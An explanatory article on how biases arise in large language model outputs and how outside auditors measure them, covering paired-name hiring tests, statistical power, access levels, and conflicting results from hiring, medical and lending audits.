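# Biases in large language model outputs and how well outsiders can detect them

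## What is a bias in a language model's answers, and what can an outsider see?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and tools that sort job applications, assess loans or summarise the news. A model's output is biased when some feature of the input or the setting systematically shifts it. The feature may be an applicant's name, the political party in a question, the order of the options or the language of the question. Companies keep the inner workings of most leading models private, so outside researchers usually look for biases by sending questions and comparing the answers.

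### How a model comes to give an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes building a model in stages. Developers first collect and filter a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, an algorithm has the model predict this text and adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) when a prediction is wrong. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers and reward it for answers that human raters prefer and, in fields such as mathematics, for answers that a program confirms are correct.

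The company then builds a product around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A user's question is therefore only part of what the model receives. A system prompt containing the operator's instructions usually comes before the question, and the product may add retrieved documents or earlier messages. The model uses all of this to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token.

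A bias can enter at each of these points, and for stereotypes about social groups the best evidence points to pre-training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved as its training progresses. They measured whether each copy gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, than to the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within the first 6.82% of pre-training and changed little afterwards. The model also tended to favour a stereotyped sentence more strongly when the stereotyped pair of words occurred together more often in the training text. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) came to a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, the systematic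 errors of judgement that psychologists study in people, because models with the same pre-training resembled one another more closely than models with the same post-training data.

Both studies used open models, and the first scored preferences between ready-made sentences. A commercial assistant goes through much heavier post-training and gives advice or decisions, so its other biases may well arise during post-training. For example, raters may reward a certain tone towards a government, or the developer's written rules may call for caution on one subject but not another.

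Knowing how a model was trained does not tell an outsider which biases it has. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Overall scores on one stereotype test differed by at most 3.94 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44. Changes to the training data also had inconsistent effects. Leaving out text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to an even balance on two tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions on those tests.

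System prompts add a source of bias after training. The model's provider writes instructions, and companies that build on the model can add more. They don't see each other's additions, and the user sees none of the instructions. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. The outputs varied with the placement. Retrieved documents can also bias an answer without any change to the model. If a search tool returns mostly official statements from one side of a conflict, the answer may favor that side.

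### A shift is a measurement, unfairness is a judgement

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 155 never defined the word "bias". Some definitions include unfairness, while others only describe a difference in treatment. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (2023), from the international standards committee JTC 1, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, likewise call any systematic shift in decisions a bias if an attribute of the input causes it, and leave open whether the shift is wrong. The descriptive definition suits testing better because a test can establish that a shift exists, but not that it is wrong.

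Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and an auditor prepares two copies of each of 1,000 applications. In one trial, the copies differ only in the applicant's income, and the model approves 640 of the higher-income copies and 560 of the others, a gap of 8 percentage points. In a second trial, the copies differ only in the applicant's religion, and the model approves 640 with one religion and 560 with the other. The measured bias is the same in both trials, but only the second gap is discrimination. Income affects whether a borrower can repay, so a careful lender has to consider it, while religion has no bearing on repayment.

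The two cases can't be told apart from their figures alone, so the standard has to come from outside the test. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) therefore have the auditor write down beforehand which characteristics a decision should depend on and which it should ignore. Some features are harder to classify than income or religion. A postcode, for example, may indicate both a house's value and its owner's ethnicity. The religious case resembles a real finding by Arcuschin and colleagues. When they added a single sentence about religious affiliation to loan applications, the model Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

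Bias in this sense also differs from error. A model that refuses too many loans to everybody makes mistakes, but it has no religious bias if it refuses both versions of each application equally often. A biased model can also be accurate on average, because its errors cancel out when it is too generous to one group and too strict with another.

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, object to calling open-ended writing biased, because the word always implies a standard. For a loan decision, the law or a benchmark can supply that standard. An essay on immigration has no agreed neutral text, no decision to audit and no second output to compare it with, so they would rather describe the position from which a model's text comes. This is a good reason not to call a single essay biased, but it applies less to a comparison of two essays, because an auditor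 can produce the second output by changing only the name of the party in the request. The comparison still cannot show which of the two essays, if either, is neutral.

The biases that researchers test for fall into four broad families, according to what the auditor changes.

| Family | What changes between the inputs | Where a shift would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | A name, pronoun, age or stated religion | Decisions, scores, advice |
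| Politics and countries | The party, politician, government or country | Judgements, wording, refusals |
| Form of the question | The order of options, the phrasing, a number mentioned beforehand | The option or figure in the answer |
| Sources and language | The stated source of a claim, the retrieved documents, the language used | The facts given, the trust placed in a claim |

### Why asking again does not remove a bias

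Software picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Two loan applications that differ in one line may therefore receive different decisions even if that line had no influence. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes bias, which distorts a result systematically, from random error, which may distort a result on one occasion but "balances out on the average".

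Statisticians put this into a formula. Suppose a question has a correct numerical answer t, and the model's answers, over endless repetition, average m with variance s² (the average squared distance from m). An auditor asks n times, independently, and takes the mean. The error of that mean has two parts: the fixed distance m − t, and a chance deviation that averages zero and has variance s²/n. When one squares the sum and takes the average, the cross term vanishes, which leaves

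**expected squared error = (m − t)² + s²/n = bias² + variance/n.**

Suppose a borrower's true risk of default is 20%, and the model's estimates average 26% with a standard deviation of 12 points. The bias is 6 points, so a single answer has an expected squared error of 36 (the bias squared) + 144 (the variance) = 180, or a typical error of about 13.4 points. Averaging nine answers reduces the expected squared error to 36 + 16 = 52, or a typical error of about 7.2 points. Averaging 144 answers reduces it to 36 + 1 = 37, or about 6.1 points. Averaging more answers never brings the typical error below 6 points, because it doesn't reduce the bias. A user who asks ten times and gets similar figures can therefore tell that the noise is small, but not how large the bias is.

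Bias in the formula means distance from the correct answer, which an auditor often does not know. A paired test does not require the correct answer, because it gives the model two inputs identical except for one feature and compares the average answers. If the risk estimates average 26% for applicants of one religion and 22% for otherwise identical applicants of another, the shift is 4 percentage points whatever the true risk is. Repeating the test makes the shift easier to distinguish from noise.

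Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied a decomposition of this kind to fixed language models, generally with at least 30 answers per question. Their main measure was the share of total error that came from variance, and combining several answers reduced that share. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) showed that this share can mislead, because when a model's most common answer is correct, the method counts practically all of the remaining error as variance, however rarely the model gives a different answer. The share can then rise while the model becomes both more accurate and more consistent. Reporting the amounts of bias and variance separately is safer.

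Neither setting the temperature to zero nor requesting several estimates in one reply is a substitute for asking a question repeatedly and independently. A temperature of zero makes the answers more uniform but can also shift them. In a case from *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025), a Gemini model gave the year 1870 every time at temperature zero, but 1875, give or take five years, at temperature one. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, notes that estimates requested in a single reply depend on one another, so the division by n no longer holds. When Jhang's prompts also asked for a weight on each estimate, three measures of error rose by 2.05 to 3.88 percentage points.

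### What each level of access lets an auditor test

Anyone can use the public chat product, so an auditor can type in pairs of questions and compare the replies. These are the replies ordinary users receive, with the company's system prompt, filters and search tools in place. If the replies differ, however, the auditor cannot tell whether the model, a filter or a retrieved page caused the difference.

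A programming interface (API) lets a computer program send the questions, which makes it practical to test thousands of pairs. The auditor can usually choose a model version and write the system prompt, which brings the test closer to the model itself but further from what chat users see. Some of the setup is still hidden. Jhang, who tested recent commercial models through developer tools, could not fully observe the providers' system prompts, sampling controls and server seeds, and could not verify whether a provider had changed or rerouted the service behind a model's name.

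Both of these are black-box access, meaning that the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs but sees nothing in between. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard it as the minimum for a meaningful audit, partly because an observed answer is definite evidence about the system that gave it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, stress its limits. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so an auditor finds only what the chosen questions bring out.

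Some interfaces also return output probabilities, a form of grey-box access. If a model approves one version of an application with probability 0.62 and the other with probability 0.58, an auditor who sees these probabilities can find the gap with two requests. An auditor who sees only decisions needs about 1,200 answers to each version before the gap reaches twice its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. Probabilities save fewer requests when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of the final word then depends on that reasoning. Companies have a motive to withhold these probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that an outsider can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

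With white-box access, an auditor can inspect a model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for download. The auditor can look for the internal trace of a concept such as gender, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the model's decision changes. This method can test for influences that no single name or pronoun captures. The auditor can also train the model further to bring out behaviour that ordinary questions miss.

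Even full access to the weights does not include the training data or the developer's records. Casper and colleagues classify access to these materials separately, as "outside-the-box" access. The materials let an auditor trace a bias to a probable cause. Yahia and colleagues could compare stereotypes with word patterns in the training text only because the developers of their models had published that text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows little about how developers build the most advanced commercial models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. An outsider who finds a bias in such a product can usually demonstrate the shift but cannot say which stage produced it.

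## Do models treat people differently by race or gender?

Many language models answer slightly differently about people who differ only in race or gender. In recent hiring tests, the gaps are mostly below two or three percentage points, and they favour women and Black applicants more often than men and White applicants. Which group is favoured can depend on the decision the model makes and the detail that signals the applicant's race or gender.

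### A test borrowed from field experiments

The paired test comes from research on human employers, which British researchers had begun by 1970. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Most employers received four, two with distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and two with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington. The researchers assigned the names at random, so only the names could explain a systematic difference in the replies. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names.

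That gap was the net result of employers favouring the White names for 8.4% of the adverts and the Black names for 3.5%. For the other 88% or so, employers treated the names equally, usually by calling nobody. Names are also an imperfect cue to race, since an employer may overlook them or read social class into them. To limit the first problem, Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped the unclear ones.

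*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) repeated the experiment with about 84,000 applications to 108 large companies, sending up to four Black–White pairs to each job. Employers contacted 24% of all applicants, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Men and women did equally well on average even though some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an average gap of zero doesn't rule out bias.

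A human recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so field researchers have to vary the résumés and space them out. A model reached through a programming interface handles each request separately, so an auditor can send it thousands of pairs of texts that differ only in the name.

### What 14 models did with the same résumés

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the design of Kline and colleagues to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They drew 6,007 real entry-level job postings in the United States and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name. One posting was excluded because of missing data, which left 24,024 pairs for each model.

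Gao and colleagues used a system prompt to make the model act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview. They set the temperature to zero and switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 models. For gender, they compared male and female versions of the profiles, with 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. In the table below, a positive gap means the model favoured White names or men, and a negative gap means it favoured Black names or women.

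| Model | Race gap, points (95% interval) | Gender gap, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | +1.92 (+1.71 to +2.13) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to +0.35) |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | −0.68 (−0.93 to −0.43) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | −0.53 (−0.72 to −0.34) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
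| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.29 to +0.22) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.03) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 (−0.59 to −0.23) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) |
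| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 (−0.85 to −0.42) |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that clearly favoured White names or men. Its racial gap is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among human employers. Gao and colleagues describe it as larger than the human gap, but they compare it with an adjusted figure of 1.6 points. The largest gap was by gender, with Claude 3 Haiku answering yes for women 5.80 points more often than for men.

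The models also differed in how many profiles they accepted. In the race test, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% and GPT-oss-120b only 13%. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected so few applicants that its gap may not carry over to a stricter setting. GPT-oss-120b accepted 45% in the gender test under the same prompt, and Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference. Most of the commercial models tested were small, cheap versions, so the results may not hold for the same companies' strongest models.

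### Checking the arithmetic of a gap

Most pairs carry no information about bias, because the model gives both applicants the same answer. The evidence lies in the discordant pairs, in which one applicant gets a yes and the other a no. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 of them, or 5.8% of all pairs. The White name won in 953 and the Black name in 443. The gap follows directly:

**(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.**

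McNemar's test asks whether chance could produce so uneven a split. If names had no systematic effect, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin, and each side would win about 698 times. With b wins for one side and c for the other, the test statistic is

**χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.**

The 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only one time in 20, so a value of 186 practically rules out chance.

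A model can respond to names even when the average gap between groups is small. GPT-oss-120b's decision differed between the two names in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total and twice as many as for GPT-3.5-turbo. These pairs split almost evenly, with 1,382 favoring one group and 1,421 the other. Some of the reversals may come from particular names and some from instability in the model's answers. Either way, they matter to the individual applicant, and the average gap does not show them.

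### How many pairs an auditor needs

An audit that finds no gap may simply have been too small. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, give a formula for the smallest average difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time:

**smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × s / √n.**

Here n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The factor 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detection. In a yes-or-no test each pair scores +1, −1 or 0, so when the gap is small, s² is roughly the share of discordant pairs. With the 5.8% that GPT-3.5-turbo produced, the formula rearranges to

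**n = 2.80² × 0.058 / gap².**

Detecting a gap of 2 points (0.02) therefore takes about 1,140 pairs. Detecting a gap of half a point, one quarter the size, takes 16 times as many, or about 18,200. A test's detection floor is the smallest effect it could reliably have found. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the 24,024 pairs gave a floor of about 0.44 points. An audit with 200 pairs and the same share of discordant pairs would have a floor of about 4.8 points, larger than every racial gap in the table.

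The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues used each posting in four pairs. A posting that brings out a bias once may do so again, in which case its four pairs contain less information than pairs from four separate postings would. To account for this clustering, they drew 6,006 postings at random from the original 6,006, allowing repeats and keeping each posting's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points. A calculation that ignores clustering gives the same figures, so reusing postings had little effect on the interval here.

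In other designs, it matters a great deal whether cases or individual answers are counted. Young and Matthews gave the models six pain cases of their own, many times each. If the case is the proper unit, the strongest possible result is that all six lean the same way, which would happen by chance 2 times in 64, or about 3%. But they compared seven patient identities with a White man, and correcting for seven comparisons requires a probability below 1%. Repeating the questions could therefore never have made those six cases conclusive, and the study's findings depend mainly on a second set of 50 cases.

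Such corrections are necessary because every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If 14 unbiased models are tested independently, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each model's p-value must be no higher than 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. The racial gaps for Grok 4.1 Fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.041) don't meet that threshold. After correction, one model favours White names, seven favour Black names, and six show no clear racial gap.

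### Has the bias reversed since 2023?

Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias has reversed direction between model generations, and they suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. Their data firmly establish that many models since 2024 favour Black names in this task, but the comparison includes only one earlier model.

Other evidence from the same period conflicts with this. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used the files of 801 real applicants for teaching posts in Texas, including résumés and interview transcripts. They made eight versions of each file, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns, titles and colleges. Eight models then rated the applicants from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 gave moderately higher ratings to women and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants,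 the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found with GPT-3.5-turbo. The other models, which included Claude 2 and Claude Instant from 2023, generally showed the same tendency as GPT-3.5.

The result for GPT-3.5 held when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and they set different tasks. Gaebler and colleagues had the model rate a full file, while the other study asked for a one-word answer to a short profile. At least part of the apparent change since 2023 could therefore come from the task rather than the year.

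A later summary, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, reports the same modest advantage for women and minorities across 11 models and suggests that "overcorrection in post-training" may be the cause. This is plausible because developers train assistants to avoid prejudice, but it remains an inference. Neither study tested it directly by comparing a model before and after post-training. Release date alone also explains little about the difference between the two Llama models, which came out four months apart. The smaller one has a gap of 3.01 points, while the larger one has almost none.

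The newest large study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), started with 2,484 anonymous résumés. It made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models read every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training, and estimated a salary among other tasks. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The models included GPT-4o-mini and a version of DeepSeek. Models with those names favoured women in the table above.

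The male and female versions also differed in wording, though, as well as in names and pronouns. The men's résumés contained words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in those terms. Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 résumés and combined each kind of name with each kind of wording. The results below are for the ordinary recruiter's role.

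| Model | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded wording | Total salary gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the wording accounts for the whole salary gap, so its estimates do not contradict its preference for women in the yes-or-no test. DeepSeek's results are harder to reconcile, because a man's name alone raised the salary estimate, while DeepSeek-V3.1 gave more yes answers for women in the test by Gao and colleagues. A model may well favour women for interviews and men for pay, but the two tests also used different model versions and prompts. The name also had a less consistent effect than the wording. In the senior expert's role, the name's effect was significant only for Llama, whereas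 male-coded wording raised the estimate in all four models and both roles.

The models showed no such consistent pattern for race. When they acted as recruiters, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. Results vary even more across audits of similar decisions. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates once the prompts contained realistic context, while *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found no gap that remained significant after correction.

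### Dialect, affiliations and other cues

Besides names, Keita and colleagues used a line on affiliations and, for some groups, a language to signal each applicant's group. When they asked four models to identify the group, the models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the White versions in only 8% of cases. In the rest, they mostly answered that they could not tell. A measured gap between "Black" and "White" résumés may therefore reflect the difference between a résumé that signals a group and one that signals none. The affiliations could also change the decision for a legitimate reason, if they count as relevant experience.

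Some of the strongest evidence that a model can pass one bias test and fail another comes from studies of dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises work by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who compared what models wrote about African Americans when the prompt stated their race and when it only contained text in African American English. The models gave comparatively positive descriptions when race was stated, but when given only the dialect, they judged the speakers negatively and suggested less prestigious jobs for them. The contrast was sharpest in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4. Post-training had apparently changed how these models responded to the word "Black" without removing the underlying negative association.

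Bai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by adapting the implicit association test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people link a group with a quality. They had models sort words between two groups or choose between two people, instead of asking whether the models agreed with a stereotype. GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard questionnaires but made stereotyped associations in these tasks, most strongly for race. Larger models tended to show more of this bias. An association between words is weaker evidence than a decision about an applicant, because a model can make the association without acting on it when it evaluates someone.

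Newer results don't all follow this pattern. Haq and Saldías asked two open models for a sentence on gender, race, religion or politics and collected more than 24,000 responses. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. They almost never refused requests written in African American or Singaporean English, but their answers to those requests were more negative on sensitive topics. The experiment used only one phrasing per dialect, so it can't fully separate the effect of the dialect from that of the wording. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that naming a person as a dialect speaker increased bias more than dialect text did, the reverse of Hofmann's contrast.

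*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels within one design. According to Young and Matthews, who summarise its results from 14.8 million prompts, cues for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways, and the direction of the measured bias could depend on the cue. A result from a name test therefore may not hold for other cues, so an auditor who wants to know how a model treats Black applicants has to test the cues that real applications contain.

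### Medicine and lending

Doctors in the United States give less pain treatment to patients from racial minorities, and a model trained on medical text could learn to do the same. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in November 2026, using six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or suggesting them with a name, and asked for a pain score and a decision on opioids. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The few differences that remained significant within a single model favoured Black patients.

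There is positive evidence that any gap in pain scores is small. Young and Matthews ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the plausible range of an effect lies entirely inside a margin the researcher considers negligible. Every difference in pain score was smaller than one point on the scale from 0 to 10, and for the clinician's cases all but one of 238 were smaller than a quarter of a point. The results for opioid decisions were less certain. In a preliminary study of four models, differences of about 20 percentage points remained possible.

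Researchers have also measured how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. This rate, called the noise floor, matters because some medical audits count the decisions that flip when the patient's sex changes. In one audit of emergency triage, between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions flipped, depending on the model. Another study found that models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when researchers repeated the same prompt. A flip rate is therefore evidence of bias only if it exceeds the model's noise floor, or if the flips mostly go in one direction. In the pain study, the choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. One configuration chose the high opioid dose for a White man in 6% of its answers, while another chose it for the same man in 93%.

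Tests on lending have found much larger gaps. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) changed the neighbourhood in real mortgage applications from a mostly White census tract (a small statistical area) to a mostly minority one, while keeping the finances the same. Three of the four models rejected the minority-tract versions significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. It also increased the difference between the two versions in how often the models gave "Other" as the reason for a rejection, a reason that applicants can hardly contest.

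All four were small open models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to stronger ones. The result still shows a weakness of tests that change only names, because the gap would remain even if a lender deleted every name from these applications. Gaebler and colleagues found the same problem with their teaching applicants. After they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender, models could still infer both from the rest of the file, and the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed.

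## Why do audits of the same kind of decision disagree?

Researchers who test how language models treat applicants have variously found that the models favour women and minorities, penalise them, or treat them no differently. Much of this disagreement comes from how the tests are designed. A model's answer can change with the detail that signals a person's group, the form of the question and the wording around it. Some audits are also too small to detect the gaps that others report.

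*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of models that assessed people. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite and two had mixed results. Results sometimes conflict within a single study. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B choose from a set of job candidates, and both favoured women's names. When the same models set a salary for one candidate at a time, they offered women less than equally qualified men.

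Recent audits differ just as much. Lukk had models judge appeals for financial help. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had models rate how well a job suited a candidate. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) covered hiring, lending and emergency triage.

| Audit | Models | Cue to race | Question | Realism | Racial gap |
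|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14 | Names | Interview, yes or no | Real job adverts, constructed profiles | From 2.12 points for White names to 3.01 points for Black names |
| Lukk | 14 | Names | Rating from 1 to 5, ranking | Appeals modelled on real campaigns | Ratings favour minorities; rankings put Asian names behind White ones |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | 6 small open models | Stated race | Rating from 1 to 10 | Invented adverts and profiles | Non-White candidates score much lower when the advert stresses cultural fit |
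| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 | Names | Rating, yes or no, ranking | Short invented files | None significant after correction |

### The cue, the wording and the form of the answer

The type of cue can matter more than the group it signals. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* measured how much each cue changed a model's advice on health, pay or the law compared with giving no cue. The changes for Black and White users were almost identical when the type of cue was the same (a correlation of 0.98), but different cues for the same group produced changes with a correlation of only 0.66. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the racial gap depended on the cue.

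Results also depend on the text around the cue. Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote two versions of 20 job adverts, one welcoming under-represented candidates and one with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The second version sharply lowered the scores of candidates labelled as non-White. But the models were rating how well the job suited the candidate, so a low score may partly reflect how unwelcoming the advert was.

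A forced choice can turn a slight leaning into a definite answer. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models complete sentences with one of two first names. Across 300,000 answers, the models chose more typically White names more often, although the result depended heavily on the sentence. A model that rates two otherwise identical applications separately can give both the same score, which shows no preference.

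Yes-or-no questions can hide a real change in how a model rates a candidate. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. The average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. If a name lowered an applicant's score by 12 points, an audit that recorded only those decisions would miss the effect in the same way.

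Rewording a question has a smaller but measurable effect. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, wording the question five ways. The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the combinations of model and stereotype. Some of those changes were noise. Across three wordings, 10.5% of answers changed, compared with 6.3% across three repeats of the same wording. Changing the task had a larger effect. When Gan and colleagues put the same stereotypes into four kinds of task, the model ranked as more biased changed in 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models.

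### Does ranking people side by side reverse the bias?

Lukk tested directly whether the form of the question changes the result. He wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and used names to suggest one of four races and two genders. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, or divided $10,000 among them. In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 positions below White claimants, and there was no clear difference between Black and White claimants. The same models therefore appeared to favour Asian claimants when rating appeals but penalise them when ranking appeals.

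Vohra and Ravikiran examined whether this reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They took 12 profiles for each of their three fields from *AgentFairBench* (2026), a public test set, and paired each profile with 40 names. They tested three commercial models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight ones (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). Each model rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed. The study used 40,726 requests, including those for follow-up experiments.

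In a ranking task, four identical applications under four different names are obviously a test, so both studies also used disguised bundles, in which the applications differ as well as the names. A balanced schedule separates the effect of the name from that of the application. The table below gives a simple example, with the place in the list in brackets.

| Bundle | Strongest application | Second | Third | Weakest |
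|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White (1st) | Black (2nd) | Hispanic (3rd) | Asian (4th) |
| 2 | Black (3rd) | White (4th) | Asian (1st) | Hispanic (2nd) |
| 3 | Hispanic (4th) | Asian (3rd) | White (2nd) | Black (1st) |
| 4 | Asian (2nd) | Hispanic (1st) | Black (4th) | White (3rd) |

Every group appears once at each level of quality and once in each place. A model that ranks only on quality gives each group an average rank of 2.5 across the four bundles. An average that consistently differs from 2.5 across many such sets is evidence of bias, even though no single bundle looks like a test of race.

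Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men, in three formats and three fields. None of these 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants' (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), or about one extra point in every 21 applications, which is roughly half of Lukk's figure. Yes-or-no decisions differed by only 0.2 percentage points, and there was no clear gap in the rankings.

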